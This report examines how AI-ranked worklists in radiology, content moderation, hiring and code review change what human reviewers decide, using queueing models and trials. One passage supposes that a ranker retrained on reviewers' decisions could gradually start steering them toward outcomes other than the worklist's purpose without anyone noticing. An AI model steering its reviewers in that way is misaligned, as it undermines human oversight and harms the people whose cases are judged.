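# How AI-ranked worklists influence the people who review them

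## What a ranked worklist is and how order can influence a decision

A worklist is the list of items waiting for human review, in the order the reviewer sees them. Radiologists work through lists of scans, social media moderators through posts, programmers through proposed code changes, and hiring committees through applications. Without software to sort it, the list usually runs in order of arrival, or first in, first out (FIFO). A ranker is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that scores the items and sets their order but doesn't make the decision on any of them.

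Rankers are now common in hospitals and on large platforms. Over the past decade, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 products for prioritizing scans, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). Their uses include head scans, chest X-rays, scans of the lung arteries and stroke imaging, according to *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026). Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a shift from reading reports in chronological order toward ranking them by how fast a post is spreading, how much harm it could do and how likely it is to break a rule.

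### One application's path through a worklist

*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker small enough to follow from end to end. It runs on a national platform for academic job vacancies, where one assistant professor opening can draw well over a hundred CVs that a small committee must read by a deadline.

A committee member pastes in the job posting and uploads the CVs. The software converts each file to text and removes names, addresses, birth dates and similar identifiers, but keeps the names of universities because they carry information about relevance. It then represents the CV and the posting each as a list of 384 numbers, measures how similar the two lists are, and combines the result with a measure of matching keywords to give the CV a score from 0 to 100. The software ranks the CVs by score and shows them to the committee in three priority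 groups.

A reviewer reads the CV and labels it relevant or irrelevant. If the label and the score disagree strongly, the software shows a warning that suggests a second look, and the reviewer can keep or change the label. Once the committee has labeled three relevant and three irrelevant CVs, the software trains a small statistical model on those labels and rescores the pile. It does this again after every further label, in well under a second. The label on the first CV therefore helps determine how soon the committee sees the CV at position 200. When the session ends, the software discards the model.

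Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, runs the same loop over millions of decisions and uses each one to train its technology. Moderators also record which policy a post violates, and Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that these labels improve the algorithms that search for harmful content. Not every ranker learns from its reviewers in this way. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested a ranker on 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts, and the software did not change during the trial.

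A ranker will put some items in the wrong place. A false negative is a positive item, such as a scan with a cancer, that the ranker or the reviewer mistakes for a negative one. If the ranker makes this mistake, the scan moves toward the bottom of the list, where a radiologist can still catch the cancer, but if the radiologist makes it, the cancer goes unreported. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, looked for a way to counteract the ranker's false negatives, because X-rays sent to the end of the list could wait dangerously long.

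How much a ranker rearranges a list also depends on prevalence, the share of items that are truly positive. In the trial by Woznitza and colleagues, doctors diagnosed 558 lung cancers, equal to 0.6% of the X-rays. At that rate, 1,000 X-rays would include six with cancer. Suppose a ranker moves five of those six to the top, along with a tenth of the healthy ones. The top part then holds about 104 X-rays, nearly 5% of them with cancer. The other 896 include only one with cancer, or about 0.1%. Under FIFO, a radiologist would see cancers at the same average rate throughout the day. With the ranker, a radiologist working down the list sees the same X-rays but passes from a stretch where cancer is fairly common to a much longer one where it is almost absent.

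### Reordering, flagging, advising and removing

AI can change a worklist in four ways. It can reorder the items. It can flag an item, which means visibly marking it as suspicious, whatever its position in the list. It can show a result for each item, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or an outline around a suspicious spot. It can also remove items, so that nobody reviews them.

American medical regulation separates some of these. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) covers software that tells clinicians when urgent images are ready for review. Such software may not mark a location in the image or remove cases from the reading queue. In the same issue of the Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal, the agency answered a commenter who had described three hypothetical products: one that marks regions of an image,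 one that calculates a disease risk, and one that suggests an order for a worklist. The agency assigned each to a separate legal class.

Real products can combine ordering with other features. The CV sorter orders the CVs, displays a score for each and warns of disagreements. Facebook's system ranks uncertain cases for people to review and may remove posts that it classifies with near certainty. *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection* tested software that moved emergency scans up the list and also labeled them in red, so either change could explain a difference in the readers' performance. In contrast, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage flags X-rays with signs of a collapsed lung or of fluid around the lung but does not change their order, according to the product summary that Innolitics reproduces.

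A flag can also change the reading order indirectly. In the emergency department studied in *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation*, radiologists read head scans in order of arrival until 2018. The hospital then installed software that sent a notification to their workstations when it detected a possible bleed, and they began reading scans by urgency instead.

From here on, this report concerns the effect of order alone, which few studies isolate. A trial by Woznitza and colleagues comes close. Radiologists could see the AI's marks on every X-ray, and the researchers randomized, by day and by site, only whether the software also prioritized suspicious cases. The trial doesn't fully isolate order, though, because the software prioritized cases by sending a notification to the worklist, which works partly as a flag.

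### "Prioritize, don't decide"

Defenders of rankers usually argue that people still make the decisions. Mohammadi and colleagues write of their CV sorter that when software only proposes a reading order, "the committee still reads everything and still makes every call". They reject automated screening as the wrong tool for hiring and argue that the worst their own system can do is order the CVs poorly. The FDA's definition of triage software follows similar reasoning, since every case stays in the queue and ordinary practice remains the default.

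A similar argument appears in European law. The EU's AI Act exempts some systems from its high-risk category if they perform only a preparatory task, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the European Commission's draft guidelines require a narrow interpretation of this exemption. Mohammadi and colleagues do not rely on it and classify their tool as high-risk, at what they consider the mild end of the category.

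This defence has considerable merit, since an applicant whom the committee reads late is better off than one whom a program rejects unread. But it assumes that people read everything on the list, and that they read each item equally well regardless of its position.

The CV sorter's own rationale casts doubt on both assumptions. Mohammadi and colleagues measure its success by how little of the pile a committee must read to find 95% of the relevant candidates, which was about half in a test on synthetic CVs. This saves time only if the committee stops early, and they mention CVs that a committee "would otherwise skip". The second assumption is in doubt because they introduce the tool by observing that, in an arbitrary order, some strong candidates get read last "by tired eyes". Tired readers could also disadvantage anyone the software moves down. No human readers took part in the evaluation,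 so it tests neither assumption.

Someone always has to be read last, and if the ranker is good at identifying weak applications, a tired reader does less damage on average among those than among a random selection. This is little help to a strong candidate whom the ranker has misjudged. Under FIFO, tired reading falls on applicants more or less by chance, but in a ranked pile it falls on those the software has already marked down, so the committee reads least carefully where the software most needs correcting.

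The FDA warns that a ranker may fail to prioritize a positive scan, which may lead to incorrect or delayed care, and that ranking may delay the review of other patients' scans. To address these risks, it requires testing and labeling. Manufacturers must report the algorithm's accuracy and demonstrate effective triage, for example by showing faster review of the prioritized images. They do not have to measure how well radiologists read lower-ranked images.

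### Defining an order effect

Whether people read equally well at every position is something researchers can measure, given a definition. An order effect is any difference in the outcome of review that comes from the order of the items and from nothing else. Take a fixed set of items, the same reviewers, and the same information about each item. Let Y(i, P) be the outcome for item i when the reviewers see the set in order P. The outcome might be the decision (1 for positive, 0 for negative), the time before anyone opens the item, or whether anyone opens it at all. The effect on item i of using order P instead of order Q is then:

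E(i) = Y(i, P) − Y(i, Q)

In most studies Q is FIFO. Since reviewers are not perfectly consistent, it makes sense to treat Y as an average over many readings.

For example, a radiologist has two chest X-rays to read. X-ray A shows a large, obvious tumor and X-ray B shows a faint shadow. Suppose radiologists who read B first report the shadow as suspicious 70 times in 100, while those who read B straight after A report it 60 times in 100, perhaps because it looks slight by comparison. Putting A first then has an order effect of 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 on the decision about B. If the shadow is a cancer, that is ten more misses in every hundred readings, even though the image and the readers' skill are the same. Everyone reports the tumor in A whichever X-ray comes first, so order has no effect on that decision.

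If X-rays A and B each take five minutes to read in either order, putting A first makes B's patient wait five minutes longer and A's patient five minutes less, so the total wait stays the same. The effects of order on decisions don't have to balance this way, so one order can lead to more mistakes in total than another.

An experiment outside worklists shows that order can matter even when the information stays the same. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read an AI summary and a set of user reviews, in either order, then reported their attitude and intention to buy. Their answers more closely followed the direction of what they had read when the AI summary came first, with a coefficient of 0.25 for attitude (standard error 0.05) and 0.22 for purchase intent. Most of the difference came from the summary, which carried more weight when it came first. The user reviews counted about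 equally in both positions. These participants were weighing two pieces of evidence for one judgment, whereas a moderator or radiologist judges each item separately, so the coefficients are not estimates of the size of any effect in a worklist.

### Why the influence is hard to see

If software reports that a scan contains no bleed, a radiologist can look at the scan and check whether the report is right. The radiologist can't check position 180 in a worklist in the same way, because a position doesn't state a finding.

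An auditor can't detect an order effect from a single decision either. The file shows that a qualified person opened the item, had all the information and signed the result, but not what that person would have decided if the item had come up two hours earlier. Asking the same person to review the item again wouldn't settle this, because they have already seen it. Detecting an order effect requires comparing many decisions made with the items in different orders.

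Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes a related point about larger choices, such as a career. A human operator may stay responsible for the final decision while the system shapes their judgment by shifting their attention and confidence, and a ranked set of paths can still look like a free choice. Ji's philosophical argument gives a reason why people might not notice this influence, but no evidence of how often it occurs.

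When a ranker is retrained on reviewers' decisions, any effect the order had on those decisions enters the training data as if it were a fact about the item. Without anyone intending it, the ranker could gradually begin steering, which means ordering items in a way that systematically moves reviewers' decisions toward an outcome other than the worklist's purpose.

### Five routes from order to outcome

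Order can affect the outcome of review in at least five ways:

- Delay: an item lower in the list waits longer for its first look, even if reviewers read everything and read it equally well.
- Attention: reviewers may examine the items they meet early more closely than the ones they meet late.
- Fatigue: an item near the end of a session gets a reviewer who has been working for hours and may detect less.
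- Standard of judgment: the neighboring items, or the rank itself, may change how much evidence a reviewer wants before calling an item positive.
- Coverage: if the reviewers' time runs out before the list does, nobody looks at the items at the bottom.

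## Delay: who waits longer when AI reorders radiology scans

Delay is the easiest of the five routes to calculate, because the calculation requires no assumption about how order affects the way a reviewer thinks. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much longer patients wait when AI moves other scans ahead of theirs.

### A worklist with two priorities

Suppose one radiologist needs five minutes on average to read a scan, and ten scans an hour arrive at random moments. The reading times follow an exponential distribution, which means that most are short and a few are very long. Ten scans take 50 minutes to read, so the radiologist is busy for five sixths of the time. This fraction is the load, ρ. Although the radiologist has time to spare, a line still forms whenever several scans arrive together or one takes unusually long. Under FIFO, the average wait before the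 radiologist opens a scan is:

W = R / (1 − ρ)

R is the average time the radiologist still needs to finish the current scan when a new one arrives. In this example, the radiologist has a five-in-six chance of being busy, and a reading in progress has an average of five minutes left, so R is 4.17 minutes. Dividing R by one sixth gives a wait of 25 minutes.

Now suppose that an AI moves 20% of the scans to the front of the list, and that the radiologist finishes the scan in hand before turning to them. For two groups, the formulas that Mastrianni and colleagues use for such a list become:

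W(front) = R / (1 − ρf)

W(rest) = R / ((1 − ρf)(1 − ρ))

The load from the prioritized scans alone, ρf, is one sixth. The prioritized scans wait 5 minutes and the rest wait 30. A prioritized scan waits only for the reading in progress and for prioritized scans that arrived before it. An ordinary scan waits for everything already in line and for any prioritized scans that arrive while it waits.

The average over all the scans is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 30 = 25 minutes, exactly as under FIFO. The same holds for any share p that the AI moves forward, as long as both groups take equally long to read. The prioritized load is then pρ, and the two formulas combine to:

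p × W(front) + (1 − p) × W(rest) = R(1 − pρ) / ((1 − pρ)(1 − ρ)) = R / (1 − ρ)

Queueing theorists call this a conservation law. A more accurate AI changes who waits, but it can't shorten the average wait by reordering alone. Letting prioritized scans interrupt the one being read doesn't help either. The wait becomes 1 minute for prioritized scans and 31 minutes for the rest, and the average is still 25. If the two groups take different times to read, the average stays fixed only when each scan is weighted by its reading time. Moving quick scans forward can then lower the unweighted average. The law also assumes that the radiologist gets through the whole list, which content moderators often don't.

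What patients gain therefore depends on who is in the front group. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, calculate the average wait of patients with the disease from the AI's sensitivity, the share of positive scans that it detects:

W(positive) = sensitivity × W(front) + (1 − sensitivity) × W(rest)

With a sensitivity of 85%, positive scans wait an average of 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 30 = 8.75 minutes, about 16 minutes less than under FIFO. If one scan in ten is positive, healthy patients wait an average of 26.8 minutes, almost two minutes more than before. The average for positive scans combines the 5-minute wait for those the AI detects with the 30-minute wait for the 15% it misses, which is longer than they would have waited without the AI.

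All these differences grow with the load. If only three scans an hour arrived, the FIFO wait would be under two minutes, so reordering would change very little. Thompson and colleagues, who work at the FDA, model a busier department with one radiologist, ten-minute readings and a load of 80%. They assume the AI has the average accuracy of 82 cleared products (95% sensitivity and false alarms on 11% of healthy scans) and let prioritized scans interrupt the radiologist. This cuts the average wait for a positive scan by about 36 minutes, from 40 minutes under FIFO. The same model implies that a positive scan the AI misses waits about 49 minutes. Adding a second radiologist reduces the time saved because waits are shorter to begin with.

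Minutes can matter in such a department. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of stroke trials in which, for every 15 minutes sooner treatment began, 3.9% of patients ended up with less disability.

### Emergencies that no AI is looking for

In these formulas, a positive is a patient with the one condition the AI looks for. A patient with a different emergency is placed in the back group with healthy patients. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a worklist of brain scans to see what happens to such patients. The list included patients with a blocked large artery, subdural bleeding (beneath the brain's outer membrane), or subarachnoid bleeding (in the space closer to the brain).

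In the simplest version, without subarachnoid bleeds, an AI looked only for blocked arteries. This shortened the wait for patients with blocked arteries and lengthened it for patients with subdural bleeds. The added wait was under about 15 minutes at the AI's best setting, but rose to about 50 minutes when the researchers made the AI so sensitive that it raised many false alarms. Each artery patient gained more time than each subdural patient lost, as expected from the conservation law when a small group moves ahead of a large one.

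Patients with subdural bleeds had waited longer than under FIFO, but adding a second AI that looked for those bleeds made their wait shorter than under FIFO. When the researchers then included subarachnoid bleeds, which neither AI looked for, those patients waited significantly longer than under FIFO. The researchers had ranked subarachnoid bleeds as more urgent than subdural bleeds for the exercise, so the two AIs together reversed the intended order. A few subarachnoid patients did move up the list, but only because the second AI wrongly flagged their scans as showing subdural bleeds.

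A hospital that judged each product by the patients it targets would count both as successes. No hospital data yet confirm the size of the delay, because measuring it would require knowing every condition on the list and when each scan was added and opened. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, though, because it follows from the arithmetic.

### The longest waits

Averages also don't show how long the unluckiest patients wait. To study this, Baltruschat and colleagues simulated about a million chest X-rays at a university hospital in Hamburg, with the worklist ordered in several ways. They based the timing of X-rays and reports on 1,408 real examinations and the mix of findings on 600. The AI checked for eight findings, which two radiologists had ranked by urgency, with a collapsed lung as the most urgent.

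The table gives the time in minutes from an X-ray to its finished report.

| Order of the worklist | Collapsed lung: average | Collapsed lung: longest | Normal X-ray: average | Normal X-ray: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
| AI set for few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| AI set for few misses | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
| AI set for few false alarms, with a maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
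| Perfect AI | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

The AI more than halved the average wait for X-rays showing a collapsed lung, but it missed 18% of them, and the longest wait rose by almost five hours. With a perfect AI, the longest wait was only 320 minutes, so the misses caused the long waits, not prioritization itself. The conservation law still applied with the perfect AI, but the delay fell mostly on normal X-rays, which waited longest on average and where delay would do the least harm.

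At the second, more sensitive setting, the AI missed only 5% of collapsed lungs, but the longest wait increased further, to 1,293 minutes. This is probably because the setting also produced many more false alarms, each of which went ahead of the few collapsed lungs that the AI still missed.

A maximum wait worked better. Once an X-ray had been on the list for a set time, the software moved it to the front whatever the AI had found. This cut the longest time for a collapsed lung from 1,178 minutes to 979 and added only three minutes to the average. It also protects patients from the AI's errors without anyone having to identify them. But the longest time was still longer than under first-in, first-out (FIFO) order for all eight findings, although Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that their method keeps the longest times as short as FIFO does. For fluid around the lung, it was 932 minutes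 under FIFO, 2,144 with the AI alone and 1,357 with the maximum wait added.

Each of these longest times comes from a single X-ray, and about 38,000 of the simulated X-rays showed a collapsed lung. The times therefore show how long a delay can get, but not how often delays come close to that length.

### What the early hospital studies compared

Hospitals began testing rankers on head scans several years before these models appeared. Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced machine learning in action*, ran one on 347 routine head CT scans (cross-sectional images built from X-rays) in early 2017. The software raised 94 to urgent priority, and radiologists reported bleeding in 60 of those, including scans of five outpatients with newly discovered bleeds. The median time to interpretation was 19 minutes for the upgraded scans and 512 minutes for those that stayed routine.

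*Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2023) describes this result as a reduction from 512 minutes to 19. But the two numbers come from different scans in the same weeks. Nobody measured how long the 94 scans would have waited without the software, and the upgraded scans may have caused some of the 512-minute wait by going first.

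The worked example shows how such a comparison can mislead. The prioritized scans wait 25 minutes less than the others, but only 20 minutes less than they would have under FIFO. If the AI moves half the scans forward instead of a fifth, the waits become about 7 and 43 minutes, so the gap grows to 36 minutes while the saving over FIFO falls to 18. Picking half the scans at random would produce the same gap, but sick patients' scans would not be read any sooner on average. A fair test has to compare similar patients with and without the ranker, and include the positive scans that the ranker missed.

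According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists in the study by Arbabshirani and colleagues did not know that software had changed the priorities, so they could not have sped up in response to an alert. Many later studies did not rule this out. However, the software missed 26 of 86 bleeds, and nobody measured how long those 26 cases waited.

The other triage study in the review, Ginat (2021), *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, has the same omission. The average time fell from 674 minutes to 70 for flagged outpatient scans and from 390 to 352 for inpatient scans, but did not change significantly for emergency scans. This fits the queueing models, since prioritization saves little time on scans that radiologists would have opened quickly anyway.

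#### Showing a flag or moving the scan

Many products alert the radiologist but don't reorder the worklist. *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (Bhalla and O'Connor, 2021) comments on an experiment by O'Neill and colleagues that tested whether an alert is enough. Between September 2017 and March 2019, an academic practice introduced the same bleed detector in three phases. The software first showed a pop-up on a side monitor, then marked suspicious scans in the worklist. In the final phase, the practice used the marks to move those scans up the list.

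O'Neill and colleagues adjusted waiting times for queue length and compared them with those from before the software was introduced. Neither the pop-up nor the mark made any difference. Once the AI reordered the list, flagged scans waited 12.0 minutes on average and unflagged scans 15.5. The effect was largest for routine orders. The gap of 3.5 minutes is again between flagged and unflagged scans, so it probably overstates the time saved. Still, waiting times changed only after the reordering, which suggests that radiologists mostly read scans in the order listed, even when some were flagged.

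This helps explain a disappointing result a few years later. Savage, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, followed 9,954 head scans at one center, first without AI and then with it. Reports on scans with bleeding averaged 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 with it, a difference that chance could explain. The radiologists' sensitivity was about the same (98.6% without AI and 98.9% with it), while the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.3%. Savage and colleagues conclude that their study does not support using AI to detect these bleeds. But their software only displayed a floating pop-up, much like the one that had failed for O'Neill and colleagues, so the study is good evidence against the pop-up but has little bearing on reordering.

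#### When several things change together

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), a study from Singapore, shows far larger gains. Eight radiologists reported the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice. They first worked in order of arrival without AI. After a four-week break, they worked through a list that AI had ordered, using a tool that drafted reports from the AI's findings. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82.

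The median delay for critical X-rays fell from 563 minutes to 19, but the median for normal ones, which the AI had put last, also fell, from 672 to 64. Reordering can't have produced most of this drop, because on its own it would shorten the wait for some scans only by lengthening it for others. The most likely cause is the drafting tool, since the median time spent on each report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds.

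The two rounds are also harder to compare because the radiologists reported live hospital work in the first and a saved set of X-rays they had seen before in the second. The researchers measured time from the start of the session rather than from when the patient had the X-ray, so the 876 minutes is not a patient's wait. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of ordering and drafting, and they recommend experiments that vary the two independently.

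### The LungIMPACT trial

LungIMPACT, the English trial by Woznitza and colleagues, comes much closer to isolating the effect of prioritization, because it randomized only prioritization and showed radiologists the AI's findings in both arms. *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, a summary from UCLH BRC, the lead hospital's research center, describes it as the largest randomized trial of its kind.

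The patients were adults whose general practitioners had sent them for a chest X-ray between July 2023 and December 2024. The study randomized whole weekdays, a design an auditor could also use, which gave 45,987 X-rays with prioritization and 47,339 without. On days with prioritization, the software notified staff of every X-ray it flagged as abnormal so that they could report it immediately. On the other days, staff reported X-rays in the usual order. In both arms, the radiographers who took the images could raise urgent concerns, which may have left less for the software to speed up.

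| Median time from the X-ray to | Prioritization off | Prioritization on |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan, all patients | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 269 patients with prioritization and 289 without, a similar share of each group, and the stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly either. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals introducing chest X-ray AI in this setting should not include prioritization.

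The result is less surprising given that thirteen hours is a small part of a six-week path to diagnosis, and a faster report only brings the patient sooner to the next queue. In England the median wait for a chest CT was 15 days. National guidance recommends a CT on the same day as a suspicious X-ray, but this happened only 88 times with prioritization and 84 times without. Faster reading helped when the hospital had arranged for the CT to follow at once. In an earlier trial by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients straight to a same-day CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

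The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, because its 95% confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer. The interval for time to CT is narrower, from 7% shorter to 2% longer. The result also doesn't apply to strokes or brain bleeds, where treatment may begin within the hour and saving 13 hours would matter a great deal.

Even the 13 hours may not mean a shorter average wait, because a median can fall while the average stays the same. If five X-rays each wait 20 hours, and reordering makes four wait 10 hours and the fifth 60, the median halves but the average stays at 20. In LungIMPACT, three quarters of the X-rays were reported within 93 hours with prioritization and within 99 without, so any such offsetting delay would have to be among the slowest quarter.

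The trial itself could also have lengthened waits in the "off" arm. With a typical wait of two days, many X-rays from an "off" day would still have been on the list when the next "on" day began. If radiologists worked from one shared list, the newly prioritized X-rays would have gone ahead of these older ones. The comparison between arms would then exaggerate the time saved, as comparing flagged with unflagged scans does. This would not strengthen the case for prioritization, since even the exaggerated saving did not speed up diagnosis.

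Patients whose cancers the AI missed had the most to lose. When the radiologist reported an abnormality but the AI found nothing, the median time to diagnosis was 50 days, compared with 38 days when both found something. The first group had only 22 patients, and the difference could be due to chance. The comparison also combines days when prioritization was on with days when it was off, so it does not show whether losing priority delayed anyone. Cancers the AI misses may take longer to confirm because they are faint or small.

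The same limitation applies to the trial's evidence on accuracy. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed, an unusually large check on both. The paper's flow diagram counts the disagreements in each arm, but its main tables combine the experts' verdicts from the two arms, so readers can't tell from them whether radiologists missed more on the days when the AI set the priorities.

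## Attention: what reviewers notice early and late in a code review

LungIMPACT did not settle whether radiologists miss more on X-rays that the AI doesn't prioritize. Code review offers better evidence on how position affects attention, because researchers have placed the same bug at the top of the list for some reviewers and at the bottom for others.

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project as a pull request, a set of edits that often covers several files. A colleague reads the edits, comments on particular lines, and either approves the pull request or asks for more work. Review tools such as GitHub and Gerrit list the changed files and mark the added and deleted lines in each. The files form a small worklist, but they are more connected than the cases on a radiologist's worklist because they all belong to one change. A reviewer may have to return to an earlier file to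 understand a later one, and a single approval covers all the files.

The tools sort files alphabetically by folder and file name, so core/utils.js comes before src/auth/login.js. This takes no analysis of the code and lets programmers predict where to find a file. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports a survey of 1,355 developers. Of those who answered the question about alphabetical order, only 10.2% called it optimal for reviewing, and 53.9% called it suboptimal.

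If reviewers find fewer problems near the bottom of an AI-ranked list, there may simply be fewer problems there. Alphabetical order doesn't depend on how suspicious a file looks, so code review with alphabetically listed files gives researchers a natural experiment, in which file position already varies without their intervention. The experiment is imperfect because programmers don't name files at random.

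### Comments thin out down the list

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (*First Come First Served*, 2022) collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub, of which 26,685 had review comments. Files near the top of a pull request's file list received more comments than files near the bottom. The correlation between position and number of comments was −0.20, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one.

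Later files might attract fewer comments for other reasons, such as having fewer changes. Fregnan and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that accounted for the number of lines added and deleted, the number of commenters, and whether the file contained tests. They limited it to pull requests with three to ten files, all in Java. They also excluded bot comments and counted only the first comment in each discussion, so that a long argument about one line wouldn't count as extra attention.

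A file's position still mattered. The model's coefficients imply that the last of five files has about 24% lower odds of receiving any comment than the first. Comments often lead programmers to revise their code, which can change the list of files, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the code as first submitted, and the difference in odds shrank to about 16%.

A reanalysis of the same data, Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments*, found a steeper decline, with each successive file getting about 16% fewer comments than the one before. At that rate, the fifth file would get about half as many comments as the first. The model covered pull requests with fewer than ten files and at least one comment, and did not account for differences between programming languages. It explained 36% of the variation, and the blog calls it a rough guide.

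### Swapping two bugs

Later files might get fewer comments because they contain fewer mistakes. To rule this out, Fregnan and colleagues ran an experiment using a change to five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each, with one bug planted in the first file and another in the last. They swapped these two files for about half the participants, chosen at random, and renamed them so that the list stayed alphabetical. Participants didn't know that the files contained planted bugs or that the study was about position. The analysis included 106 people who finished the experiment and had either left a comment or spent at least ten minutes on the review.

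One bug, which Fregnan and colleagues call the corner-case bug, was in code that calculated a customer's discount. According to the documentation, members at levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code gave level 2 members no discount. The other bug was in a list of shipping rates by country. The UK entry lacked the "break" instruction that should end it, so the program would continue to the rule for all other countries and double the UK price.

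| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Putting the corner-case bug last lowered the odds of finding it by 64%. The odds, meaning the number of people who found the bug divided by the number who missed it, fell from 34/22 (1.55) to 18/32 (0.56). The probability of finding it fell by 25 percentage points, an order effect of −0.25.

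Reviewers also found the missing-break bug more often when its file came first, but the difference was smaller and chance could explain it (p = 0.35). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers can recognize a missing "break" on sight, whereas to find the corner-case bug they must read the documentation and compare it with the code. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that position affected one bug and not the other. The counts for the missing-break bug give a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 3.1 for how many times higher the odds of finding it were when its file came first, which includes the corner-case result of 2.75.

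Every participant had one bug in the first file and one in the last, so the results for the two bugs can also be tested together. Of the 106 participants, 26 found both bugs, 30 found neither, and 50 found exactly one. Of those 50, 34 found the bug in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Overall, participants found 57% of the bugs in the first file and 40% of those in the last.

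The experiment also recorded which files were visible on each participant's screen. The first file was visible for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. Participants weren't necessarily reading a file whenever it was visible, and many probably had the first one on screen while they were getting used to the task. The gap may therefore exaggerate the difference in reading time, but it is consistent with the difference in bugs found.

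Fregnan and colleagues offer two possible explanations. People tend to pay less attention to later items in a sequence, which psychologists call attention decrement. Reviewers may also fill their working memory, the small amount of information they can hold in mind at once, with details from the earlier files. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Fatigue from hours of work is a less likely cause in a review this short.

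According to the reanalysis by Shape of Code, being in the first file improved a bug's chance of detection about as much as the reviewer having three more years of Java experience. Yet the model explained almost none of the variation between reviewers. Both findings can hold because more than half the participants found both bugs or neither. Position is a weak predictor of whether a particular reviewer will catch a particular bug, but over thousands of reviews it could change how many bugs get through.

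### Whether reviewers notice

After the review, Fregnan and colleagues showed the participants both bugs and asked whether position might have affected their ability to find them. Most said no (72.6% for the corner-case bug and 76.4% for the missing-break bug).

This is the best evidence that reviewers don't notice the influence of order, but it is weaker than it looks. Moving the corner-case bug changed the result for a net 25% of participants, so many of those who said order didn't influence them may have been right. Each participant reviewed the code only once, so the experiment can't show which of them were wrong.

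In their survey, Rahman and colleagues also asked developers whether file order had ever affected their ability to detect bugs. While 63.9% answered "yes" or "maybe", only about 8% said "yes". "Maybe" is a sensible answer from developers who have never seen how they would have done with the files in another order. Auditors therefore can't replace measuring what reviewers find with asking them about order.

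### Larger data sets with weaker effects

Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, repeated the analysis of comments at the software company JetBrains. They collected 51,566 reviews of changes to IntelliJ IDEA, a program for writing code, and analyzed the 9,475 that had comments and more than one changed file. The correlation between file position and comments was −0.12, weaker than on GitHub but in the same direction, so the pattern isn't limited to open-source projects.

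Bagirov and colleagues also tested whether listing the files with the largest changes first would move commented files up. They scored each order by the position of the first commented file: 1 if it came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Alphabetical order averaged 0.538 and largest-change-first 0.560. However, they applied the new order to old reviews, written by reviewers who had seen the files alphabetically. This favors alphabetical order, as they acknowledge, so the comparison may understate the benefit of changing it. An AI ranker trained to predict comments from such reviews could likewise learn to favor files near the top of the alphabet.

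Comments show only what reviewers noticed. In *Does Order Matter?* (September 2026), Rahman, Codabux and Roy looked for bugs that reviewers missed in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of those in position 30. The correlation between position and missed bugs was 0.022, so position accounted for about 0.05% of the variation.

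Even this small increase may not be due to position. Only long pull requests have a file in position 30, and the rate of later bugs varied much more with length than with position, from over 60% for pull requests with two or three files to 35% for those with ten and over 59% for the largest. The test of position did not account for these differences. The measure of missed bugs is also broad. Rahman and colleagues identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' notes, but a fix may concern a bug that is older than the review or unrelated to it. More than half of the files counted as buggy.

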